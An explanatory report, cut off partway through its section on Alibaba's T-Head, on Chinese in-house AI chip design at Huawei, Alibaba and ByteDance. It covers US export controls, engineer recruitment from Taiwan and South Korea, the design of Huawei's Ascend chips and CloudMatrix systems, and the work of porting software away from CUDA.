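# In-house AI chip design at Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and the hiring of Taiwanese and South Korean engineers

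## The February 2026 report and how an AI chip is made

Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance are large Chinese technology companies that design their own AI chips. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and phones, Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud business, and ByteDance owns TikTok. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI models. Companies use these chips for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market. Since 2022, US export controls (government rules that forbid sales to certain buyers or countries, or require a license for them) have kept Nvidia's best products out of China.

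Most chip designers own no factory and pay a foundry to manufacture their chips. The biggest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the most advanced in mainland China is SMIC. The leading makers of memory chips, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Chinese chipmakers have sought experienced staff from Taiwan and South Korea.

### The New York Times report

On 14 February 2026, the New York Times published *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026). The article reported that the Chinese government had spent more than $150 billion on making advanced chips at home, and that Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance had started chip design businesses. Chipmakers were building dozens of factories and had hired top engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. Catching up had nevertheless become harder. One analyst in the article expected Chinese companies to make 2 percent as many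 AI chips as foreign firms in 2026, and the gap in memory was even wider.

The policy goes back to 2014, when China was the world's largest semiconductor market and 90 percent of the chips its companies used came from abroad. That year the State Council, China's top governing body, approved a plan worth billions. According to Tobin, the council vowed that China would make every part of its chip supply chain at home by 2030.

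The $150 billion is an estimate of government spending on the whole industry, not a budget for the three design businesses. It may also be too low. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* points out that private and government-linked companies have put in tens of billions more, while DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) refers to hundreds of billions from the government. According to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in American Affairs, more money is coming from the current phase of the state's main chip fund, which has about $47 billion, and from a venture fund launched in late 2025, which should eventually raise up to $144 billion for chips, AI and other "hard tech".

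The New York Times article says that chipmakers, "many working with Huawei", are building factories and have hired the engineers. It does not say that the design businesses of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance hired them. An engineer from a TSMC production line knows how to run the machines and reduce the number of defective chips, but Alibaba and ByteDance have no such line. Huawei, however, is becoming a manufacturer as well as a chip designer. It is developing its own manufacturing complex in Shenzhen, and *Innovation under Pressure* says this effort reportedly involves "aggressive talent recruitment".

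The design businesses are also older than the February report. ByteDance began building its AI chip team in 2019, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. Huawei has a longer history and was designing phone chips before it lost access to TSMC in 2020. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* judges that Huawei was slightly ahead of the American designer Qualcomm in modems at that point. Alibaba designs its chips in a unit named T-Head.

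### From architecture to software

Work on an AI chip begins with the architecture, the plan of what the chip contains and how data moves through it. The chip's performance depends heavily on the balance between arithmetic speed and memory speed. Suppose one layer of a model holds a matrix of n × n parameters. To serve a single request, the chip multiplies that matrix by a list of n numbers. It fetches n² parameters from memory and does one multiplication with each, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. If it serves b requests together, it fetches each parameter once and uses it b times. Training runs in large batches, so it benefits from fast arithmetic. Inference for users who expect a quick reply often runs in smaller batches, where memory speed tends to limit performance.

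Besides Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, China has many companies that can do this work, including specialists such as Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, reports that the country's chip design industry is nearing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion), but that AI has exposed gaps in computing architecture and senior talent. Phone chips partly support that finding. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025, yet SemiAnalysis put its architecture several generations behind those of Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Manufacturing therefore does not explain all of the lag.

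To turn the plan into circuits, engineers next describe the chip's behaviour in a specialised language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates the description into a network of transistors, arranges them on the silicon and checks that signals arrive on time. Most companies license some ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from the British company Arm, rather than design every block themselves.

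Huawei's Kirin 9000S, which SMIC manufactured on a 7 nm process, contains a licensed Arm core called the A510. So does a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung manufactured on a 4 nm process. (A process node such as 7 nm is a generation of manufacturing technology; the name does not measure any single feature.) SemiAnalysis found the two cores about equal in performance and power use. Since they share the same design, the result mostly reflects the manufacturing, and it is a good result for SMIC. But it covers only one small core and compares SMIC with Samsung, not TSMC.

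Chinese chip designers depend on foreign suppliers for electronic design automation (EDA) software and licensed circuit blocks. In August 2022 the United States restricted sales of EDA software for chips with gate-all-around transistors, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). Foundries adopt these transistors at around 3 nm and below, so the restriction does not prevent companies from designing 7 nm chips, but it makes later generations harder to design. Designers also depend on their foundry, because a layout must follow the rules of one foundry's process. If they lose that foundry, they must redo much of the layout for another.

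Tape-out is the handover of the finished design to the factory for first production. It shows that the design is complete enough to manufacture, but it shows little about how well the chip will work. TechNode reports that ByteDance's AI chip reached tape-out in 2026 and then performed below expectations.

The foundry starts from a wafer, a thin slice of very pure silicon, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern with light. China's factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. SMIC can still make 7 nm chips, which DW compares with what TSMC was making in 2018.

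Each wafer holds many dies, the pieces of silicon that become chips, and some of them do not work. Yield is the share that do. *Innovation under Pressure* cites an estimate by the analyst TP Huang that 100,000 wafers with thirty good dies each would give three million AI chips in a year. With fifteen good dies each, the same wafers would give half as many. A factory with enough machines and orders can therefore still deliver few chips. People in the industry told Tobin that SMIC's AI and phone chips are prone to defects. Reducing those defects is one way experienced production engineers could help.

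Cutting, testing and packaging come next. For an AI chip, packaging means mounting the processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. China has long done ordinary packaging on a large scale, but HBM is scarcer. In early 2026, CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, was the only mainland company with a well-evidenced path to producing HBM in meaningful quantities, mostly of older generations. Foreign parts have filled such gaps before. Analysts told Tobin that Huawei's chips, comparable to some older Nvidia models, contained key components from TSMC and Samsung.

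The packaged chips go into servers, which are connected by fast links. Chinese companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei sells systems, called supernodes, in which many chips work as one machine. These use a lot of electricity, because SMIC's chips draw more power than the best foreign ones and a supernode needs more of them. Ryu Yongwook, a specialist in US-China technology rivalry at the National University of Singapore, told DW that cheap Chinese energy partly offsets this. But cheap energy can't make up for a shortage of chips, and large systems use up a limited supply faster.

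The last step is to write the compilers and libraries, the software that turns a model into instructions for one type of chip. Nvidia's version, CUDA, has an advantage because much of the world's AI code already relies on it. A company that moves to another chip has to adapt its code, and often has to work out why a model that used to run well now runs slowly. Switching is hard but possible, and in January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had built its latest model entirely with Huawei's chips and software.

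### Why a cloud company designs its own chip

Cost is the simplest reason to design a chip in-house. A company that buys a chip also pays the seller's profit. If it designs its own, it pays a one-time cost F for engineers, software and tape-out, then a manufacturing cost c per chip instead of the market price p. It breaks even after F / (p − c) chips. If the design cost a hypothetical $500 million and each chip saved $10,000, the company would break even at 50,000 chips, a number that only a very large user of computing can reach. This formula holds only if both chips do equal work. If the in-house chip does half as much, the company needs two to replace each chip it would have bought, and the saving falls to p − 2c, which may well be negative.

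Computing is a heavy expense for Chinese AI companies. Tobin reports that Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax both spend far more on cloud services than they earn in revenue, according to their stock exchange filings. Alibaba sells cloud services, so a cheaper chip could improve its margin on every hour of computing it rents out.

A company that knows its own workload can also leave out of its chip what it does not need. Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can handle many kinds of calculation, while an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for a narrow range of tasks. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate in China's chip industry centred on the choice between the two. ByteDance chose a specialised chip modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Units, aiming for better performance and power efficiency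 on its own AI workloads. Specialisation is risky because a chip takes years to design, and the models it was meant for may have changed by the time it arrives.

*China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) links the move into chip design to rising demand for inference, export controls on Nvidia's products, and limits on Huawei's production capacity and software. Huawei is the obvious Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but it cannot make enough chips.

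An in-house design only partly protects a company against a supply cut, though, because a company without a factory still needs someone else to manufacture the chip and may have to wait for capacity. SMIC has to divide its advanced capacity among Huawei and many smaller designers. TSMC is closed to several Chinese AI chip companies that the US government has blacklisted, although it still makes 3 nm phone chips for Xiaomi. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance is working with Qualcomm on a general-purpose CPU, partly to help it secure foundry capacity.

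### US export controls since 2019

Three presidential administrations have tightened the rules, with some reversals. Most of the rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.

- **2019:** The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.
- **2020:** Washington extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer. SMIC joined the Entity List. The limits on SMIC apply to technology below 10 nm and let trade at 14 nm and above continue, as CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains.
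- **October 2022:** BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It also barred "U.S. persons" from supporting certain chip production in China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* also lists new warning signs to help foundries spot restricted designs.
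- **December 2024:** New rules widened the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including some products made outside the United States, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).
- **2025:** In January BIS set out checks for foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips. In November BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to selected Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25 percent of sales, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.
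- **2026:** A January rule moved chips of the H200's class from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In November BIS brought remote access to advanced chips under control.

The 2025 checks matter a great deal to companies that design chips but own no factory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry or packaging company can overcome this presumption in certain ways, which the November 2026 rule narrowed according to where the designer or its parent company is based. An American rule therefore applies when a Chinese company sends an AI chip design to TSMC, even though the Chinese company is buying nothing from an American company.

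The November rule also affects companies that rent computing power. Until then, US export controls did not stop a data centre abroad from giving Chinese customers remote access to chips that it could not have shipped to them, a position BIS took in 2009 and repeated in 2014. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The January rule for H200-class chips sets a ceiling of 21,000 units per chip (Federal Register, 2026), so the new threshold corresponds to about 570 chips at that ceiling. The November rule strengthens the case for a domestic chip among Chinese companies that had been renting access to restricted chips.

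### Lawful hiring, illegal recruitment and theft

The 2022 ban on support by US persons covers American citizens and permanent residents, so it can bar a Taiwanese engineer who holds a green card from certain jobs at a Chinese factory. For most engineers in Taiwan and South Korea, local law matters more.

An engineer who respects the terms of the old contract can ordinarily leave TSMC or Samsung lawfully and join a Chinese competitor for higher pay. The new employer gets the engineer's general skill, including years of practice at finding out why a machine is producing bad wafers.

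Recruitment can break local rules even when no one passes on a secret. A company might recruit through an unregistered office or conceal the real employer. An engineer in a protected field might take a job abroad without the required government permission. In such cases, an investigator has to establish how the hiring took place, and the engineer's laptop may hold no relevant evidence.

A trade secret is confidential business information that the law protects from being taken or disclosed, such as the exact temperatures, gases and timings of a production step. Copying a file of those settings is a clear case of theft. Cases that involve memory are harder, because engineers cannot forget twenty years of work when they leave, and a court may have to decide whether a remembered number is part of the engineer's skill or belongs to the former employer.

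Tobin reports that Chinese chipmakers recruited engineers who had used ASML's machines at TSMC, but does not allege any offence. Whether a particular hire broke the law depends on the contract, the permits and what the engineer took to the new job.

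## Huawei's Ascend processors

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips, designed by its chip unit, HiSilicon. Huawei sells the chips in servers and supernodes or rents them out through its cloud business. A single Ascend chip is much slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei relies on supernodes. Huawei also depends on software that lets developers use the chips well, and some of the best of it now comes from the AI company DeepSeek.

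### Inside an Ascend chip

Ascend cores use a Huawei design called DaVinci. Its central part is the cube unit, which multiplies matrices, the operation that makes up most of an AI model's arithmetic. In the Ascend 910B, this unit can multiply two 16 × 16 matrices in one clock cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). That takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each with an addition, for a total of 8,192 operations per cycle.

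Running a model also involves many operations besides matrix multiplication, such as adding two lists of numbers, finding the largest entry in a list or converting numbers between formats. Vector units perform these operations. A scalar unit handles single numbers and controls the program's loops and branches.

In the 910B, the cube and vector units sit in separate cores. Each core has its own scalar unit and instruction stream, according to *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data. There are normally two vector cores for each cube core. The 910B2, one version of the chip, has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, according to *ENEC* (2026), which presents a method for compressing AI models.

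This separation lets both kinds of core work at the same time, but it makes the chip harder to program. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the earlier ones, multiplies matrices, rescales the results and multiplies again, so data has to pass from the cube core to the vector cores and back. In the Ascend 910, the two kinds of core share no fast local memory. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on the rescaling step, describes how the cube core must write its results to the chip's global memory for the vector cores to read. The programmer must also make sure that the vector cores don't read the results before they are written.

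In ordinary processors, the hardware controls which data stay close to the arithmetic units. According to *Ascend to Science* (2026), an Ascend program must do much of this itself, copying blocks of data through a series of buffers. The last input buffers before the cube unit hold 64 KB each, enough for a block of 128 × 256 numbers at 16 bits. To load the next block while the cube unit works on the current one, the program must limit each block to half the buffer. If the blocks are badly chosen, the cube unit has to wait for data and the chip runs below its peak speed.

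The 910C has two dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes the dies as identical and joined by a fast link, and lists eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each die has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, the same as a 910B2. *AMLA* lists 64 GB of memory per die, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s).

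The 910C is close to being two 910Bs in one package. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). These figures add up only if each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two. By pairing dies, Huawei could double the speed of its product without a better manufacturing process, but each chip then uses twice as much silicon from a limited supply.

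Each die also has seven transceivers for the Unified Bus, Huawei's network inside a supernode, and a separate port for traffic between supernodes.

### Chips on sale and chips announced

Chipmakers give arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. The figure is of little use without the number format, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. BF16 numbers have 16 bits, FP8 and INT8 numbers have 8, and FP4 numbers have 4.

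| Chip | Status | Approximate speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | In production by 2024 | Half of a 910C | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | On sale; 2024 design | 780 TFLOPS BF16; 1,500 TFLOPS INT8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | In use in 2026 | 1,000 TFLOPS FP8; 2,000 TFLOPS FP4 | 128 GB | Lower than the 950DT |
| 950DT | In use in 2026 | 1,000 TFLOPS FP8; 2,000 TFLOPS FP4 | More than the 950PR | 4 TB/s |
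| 960DT | Announced for the first quarter of 2027 | 2,000 TFLOPS FP8 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Announced for the third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 TFLOPS FP8 | Not announced in September 2026 reports | Not announced in September 2026 reports |
| 970 | Announced for 2028 | Double the 960 | Larger than the 960 | Higher than the 960 |
| 980 | Announced for 2029 | Double the 970 | Larger than the 970 | Higher than the 970 |

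Most of the speeds are a system's total divided by its number of chips, so they are averages for a series. The 910B's figures are half the 910C's, and some versions of the 910B have lower ones. The 950's speeds are based on a 1,024-chip system that Huawei showed in July 2026, with 1 EFLOPS at FP8 and 2 EFLOPS at FP4 (董, *华为全联接大会*, 2026). The 950DT's bandwidth is calculated from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which reports that the 960DT has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950.

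DT stands for decode and training, and PR for prefill and recommendation. During prefill, a chip processes a user's whole prompt at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read a large part of the model from memory at every step, so the DT chips have faster memory. The 950 series is the first with memory that Huawei designs itself.

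Huawei uses a single name, such as 950PR, for several products. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis tested a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 GB of memory. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that only some dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. Huawei's approach saves parts it would otherwise have to throw away, but buyers need to know which version is on offer.

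The test also shows how outsiders can work out a chip's structure. Shan and Patel ran a program in which every memory read gives the address of the next one, so the chip cannot overlap the reads. A read took 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies of the program running and 391 with 64, which fits a chip with 56 vector cores, where the other eight copies wait for a second round. They also sorted the cores into two groups, which match the two dies, by comparing how quickly each core reached the same addresses.

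Huawei presented its newest roadmap on 17 September 2026 at its annual conference in Shanghai. The rotating chairman, Wang Tao (David Wang in English), said the 960DT would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead, according to 杨 (2026), *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. The previous roadmap gave one date for the 960 series, the fourth quarter of 2027. The 960PR's FP4 speed is double what was expected, according to the headline of Shilov (2026), *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Outside testers cannot check these figures until the chips exist. Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that some of the numbers still need a datasheet and that supply is short.

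Huawei has also announced a technique called LogicFolding. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes it only as a way to improve chips without the best equipment. Wang linked the doubling of speed in the 970 and 980 to a "tau law". Judging only by the names, LogicFolding may involve folding circuits into layers to shorten the distance signals travel, and tau may refer to delay, for which it is a common symbol. Neither account gives a mechanism or a measured gain, so LogicFolding is not yet a reason to expect the later chips to reach their targets.

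### The CloudMatrix 384 supernode

The clearest example of Huawei's large systems is the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues put the Huawei system's speed at 300 PFLOPS in dense BF16 arithmetic, which does not skip zeros. The power figures in the table come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, by Shilov.

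| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total speed, dense BF16 | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Total power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS |
| Power per chip, with its share of the network | 1.5 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Speed per watt | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.24 TFLOPS |

Huawei's system is 67 percent faster than Nvidia's but uses 3.9 times as much power, so Nvidia's does about 2.3 times as much computing per watt. (Shilov's article gives Huawei's speed lead as 166 percent, but 300 is about 67 percent more than 180.) Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power and that Nvidia's is about 2.5 times as efficient.

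Huawei compares better with Nvidia on workloads where memory matters more than arithmetic. The CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's system. Decode depends heavily on bandwidth, but the CloudMatrix uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth.

Huawei's system uses 317 kW more than the roughly 242 kW Nvidia's would need to supply the same 300 PFLOPS. At a hypothetical 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about 1.4 million yuan a year, before cooling. By comparison, large supernodes often cost tens of millions of yuan, according to Liu (2026) in *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*. Huawei's greater disadvantage is the amount of silicon it needs, which is the real constraint in China according to Patel and colleagues. Its system needs 384 chips, with 768 processor dies and 3,072 memory stacks,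 to reach the 300 PFLOPS that 120 Blackwell chips would supply.

The chips also have to exchange data fast enough to act as one machine. Huawei places eight of them in each of 48 nodes, together with four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. These switches connect to a second layer of switches in four separate racks, so any chip can reach any other. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between nodes instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. The network is expensive to build. It contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and each one uses power and can fail.

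Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each token. For decode, the team used 160 chips and put one expert on each of their 320 dies, so tokens had to travel to the right dies and back in every such layer. With 256 dies, the outward trip took 152 microseconds and the return trip 149. DeepSeek's own software took 194 microseconds out and 360 back on Nvidia's H800, with a conventional network between servers. This is good evidence for the network, although the bandwidth of the outward trip fell as more dies joined. The team left that bottleneck for later work.

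In the whole test, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second during decode, and each user received a new token about every 49 milliseconds. Published results for the H800 and H100, two Nvidia chips older than Blackwell, range from 1,850 to 2,325 tokens per second, so Huawei's chip was in the same range despite its lower peak speed. However, two of the three Nvidia results used larger batches, and the Huawei test assumed that 70 percent of the tokens guessed ahead of time would be correct. When the team required a token every 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. For prefill, the paper's abstract gives 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. The default setup reached 5,655.

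### Larger supernodes

The next version of Huawei's supernode is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The one Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and the company planned to start selling a version with 8,192 in the fourth quarter. The 960 supernode, due in the second half of 2027, will have up to 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS at FP8. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei intends it for models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

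The 960 supernode's network relies on near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light beside the chip package instead of in a plug-in module at the edge of the board. According to 杨, 5,500 of Huawei's new optical units will replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kW. The number of units is plausible because each carries 7.2 terabits per second, nine times as much as an 800-gigabit module, so both sets have nearly the same total capacity.

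For training, Huawei says that a cluster of 100,000 chips uses its arithmetic capacity 2.75 times as efficiently when built from 4,000-chip supernodes rather than eight-chip servers. The figure comes from a simulation in Huawei's own laboratory. Wang also said that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in conventional clusters. At exactly 40 percent, eliminating communication time would speed up training by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times. For a 2.75-fold speedup, communication would have to take up about 64 percent of training time, or Huawei would have to find savings elsewhere.

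Some people in China's chip industry doubt that customers need systems this big. Several experts told Liu that about 64 chips are enough for the vast majority of current inference and that the benefit of adding more falls quickly. One source at a chip company said that a system with hundreds of chips is much harder to cool, power and keep stable. Big mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. DeepSeek, for example, spread R1's decode over 144 Nvidia chips. For a company that runs smaller models, however, a 384-chip machine may well be a way around the shortage of fast chips rather than its preferred design.

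Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that he did not name the customers or break down the shipments. Accounts of the speech disagree about which chip the supernodes used. 杨 says the 1,000 systems used the 910C and says only that the 950 version is in large-scale commercial use, while 董 says they used the 950.

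### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and leave the details of the chip to the software underneath. Ascend's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). An adapter named torch_npu connects it to PyTorch. CANN has a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that manages memory and schedules work, and libraries of ready-made routines. It also has a graph engine that analyzes the whole model and merges steps where possible, which reduces how often the chip reads from and writes to memory.

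Zuo and colleagues describe the move to Ascend as "almost friction-free". That may be true of a model that uses only standard operations, because CANN already has a routine for each. But AI companies that serve many users also write their own kernels, short programs that perform one operation as fast as possible on one type of chip. A CUDA kernel follows the structure of an Nvidia chip, so a programmer moving it to Ascend has to divide the work between cube and vector cores, choose new block sizes and plan every transfer between buffers. Even if the new kernel gives correct results on the first day, making it fast may take months.

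The software for serving models has a similar problem. vLLM is a popular open-source program that groups requests from many users so that a chip can process them together. Its Ascend version is a separate codebase that rewrites or replaces large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, finds that the Ascend version supports only some of the CUDA version's features, and that which ones it supports varies from release to release. A company that moves to Ascend therefore has to retest the features it uses whenever vLLM changes.

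DeepSeek has taken on much of this work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six of its software projects, including its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel see this as an exchange, since Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove the chips and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

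DeepSeek's scale helps to explain why it makes the effort. The Straits Times reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Making code run 1 percent faster there would be equivalent to adding about 1,600 chips, and Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent. A company with 100 chips would gain the equivalent of one, which would hardly justify hiring kernel programmers, but it can use what DeepSeek publishes.

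The developer community appears to be growing from a small base, judging by Huawei's own figures. CANN's open-source community has about 5,270 active developers a month, and Huawei says 61 percent of CANN's developers are from outside the company. Developers can now install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website.

### Models trained and served on Ascend

Huawei counts more than 40 models trained on Ascend from the start. The most prominent so far is Zhipu's January 2026 model. The count does not cover the models' size or training time, and the leading labs are still cautious. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and its peers train their models largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run them. 吕 (2026) reports in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* that ByteDance has completed the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The report does not name the chipmaker, so this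 is not evidence for Ascend.

Ascend chips are further along in inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's figures come from live traffic on the 950DT, with prompts averaging 98,440 tokens. Half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and a single stream then ran at 137.9 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The second figure is the speed for one user, though the article's headline presents it as the output of a whole chip, which serves many users at once.

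Caching is a large part of why the first token arrives quickly. When a prompt repeats text from an earlier request, the system can load the stored results instead of recalculating them. DeepSeek's system did this for 97.2 percent of input tokens, leaving about 2,760 new tokens in an average prompt. Each chip processed 26,030 new tokens per second. Including cached tokens raises the figure to 929,600, which is 26,030 divided by the 2.8 percent of tokens that were new. At 26,030 tokens per second, a single chip would need almost four seconds to process an average prompt with nothing in the cache. Users who send long new documents would therefore get much slower service than users who continue a conversation.

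Other developers adapt the model to the hardware. The Chinese company MiniMax runs its M4 model on the 950DT and on an Alibaba chip. It cut cache memory per token to a quarter of the previous version's and moved most of the cache to solid-state drives. MiniMax says prefill became 4.48 times as fast and decode 8 times as fast. These gains come from the design of the model and its cache, so they don't show how fast the chip is.

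DeepSeek's best-known Ascend result covers only attention. On 26 November 2026 it updated FlashMLA, its library of attention kernels. On the Ascend 950, the new version reaches 425 TFLOPS in prefill, or 98.5 percent of the hardware's peak, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) reports. The September version reached 410. In decode the new version reaches 372 TFLOPS, or 86.1 percent. Decode is harder because the cache holds numbers in FP8 or FP4, which the chip must convert to BF16 before the cube unit can use them, and the conversion can't always keep up. A CITIC Securities research note, which 吕 cites, puts key parts of both prefill and decode above 98 percent, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own figure for decode.

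A result of 98.5 percent leaves programmers almost nothing to gain from this operation on this chip, but the figures imply a peak of only about 431 TFLOPS. A Blackwell chip with a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOPS would match the result at 17 percent of its capacity, and even the older 910C has a higher BF16 peak, at about 780 TFLOPS. If 431 TFLOPS is the 950's full speed at 16 bits, the newer chip's advantage lies in its smaller number formats and, for the 950DT, its faster memory.

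Attention also takes up only part of a model's running time. The rest goes to the experts, communication between chips and waiting. If attention takes 30 percent of the time, the improvement from 410 to 425 TFLOPS shortens the whole calculation by 0.3 × (1 − 410/425), or about 1 percent.

Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 shows how far a chip's actual speed can fall below its peak. The 910C's INT8 matrix multiplication routines reached 77 to 83 percent of peak speed when the team tested them alone. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, so a token takes about 74 billion operations, excluding attention. At 5,655 tokens per second in prefill, each chip performed about 418 trillion operations per second, or 28 percent of the 910C's INT8 peak.

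## Alibaba's T-Head and the Zhenwu processors

T-Head is Alibaba's chip design unit, and Zhenwu is its line of AI chips. Outside companies mostly use these chips by renting computing power from Alibaba Cloud rather than buying the hardware. This makes Alibaba Cloud a large and reliable buyer for T-Head, but it is hard to tell how the unit would do without its parent.

### From the Hanguang 800 to the V900

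Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging C-SKY Microsystems, a processor designer it had bought, with the chip team of its research arm, the DAMO Academy. T-Head's first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, appeared in 2019 and handled only inference. The Yitian 710, which followed in 2021, is a general-purpose server processor with Arm cores. It can run the operating system and feed data to AI chips but is far too slow to replace them.

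The Zhenwu chips handle both training and inference. T-Head published details of the 810E in January 2026. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reports that it has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory and exchanges data with other chips at up to 700 GB per second. The M890 came out in May, and T-Head announced the V900 on 22 September at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has since described a roadmap with the M890 in 2026, the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量，承载内外部模型训练、推理需求*.

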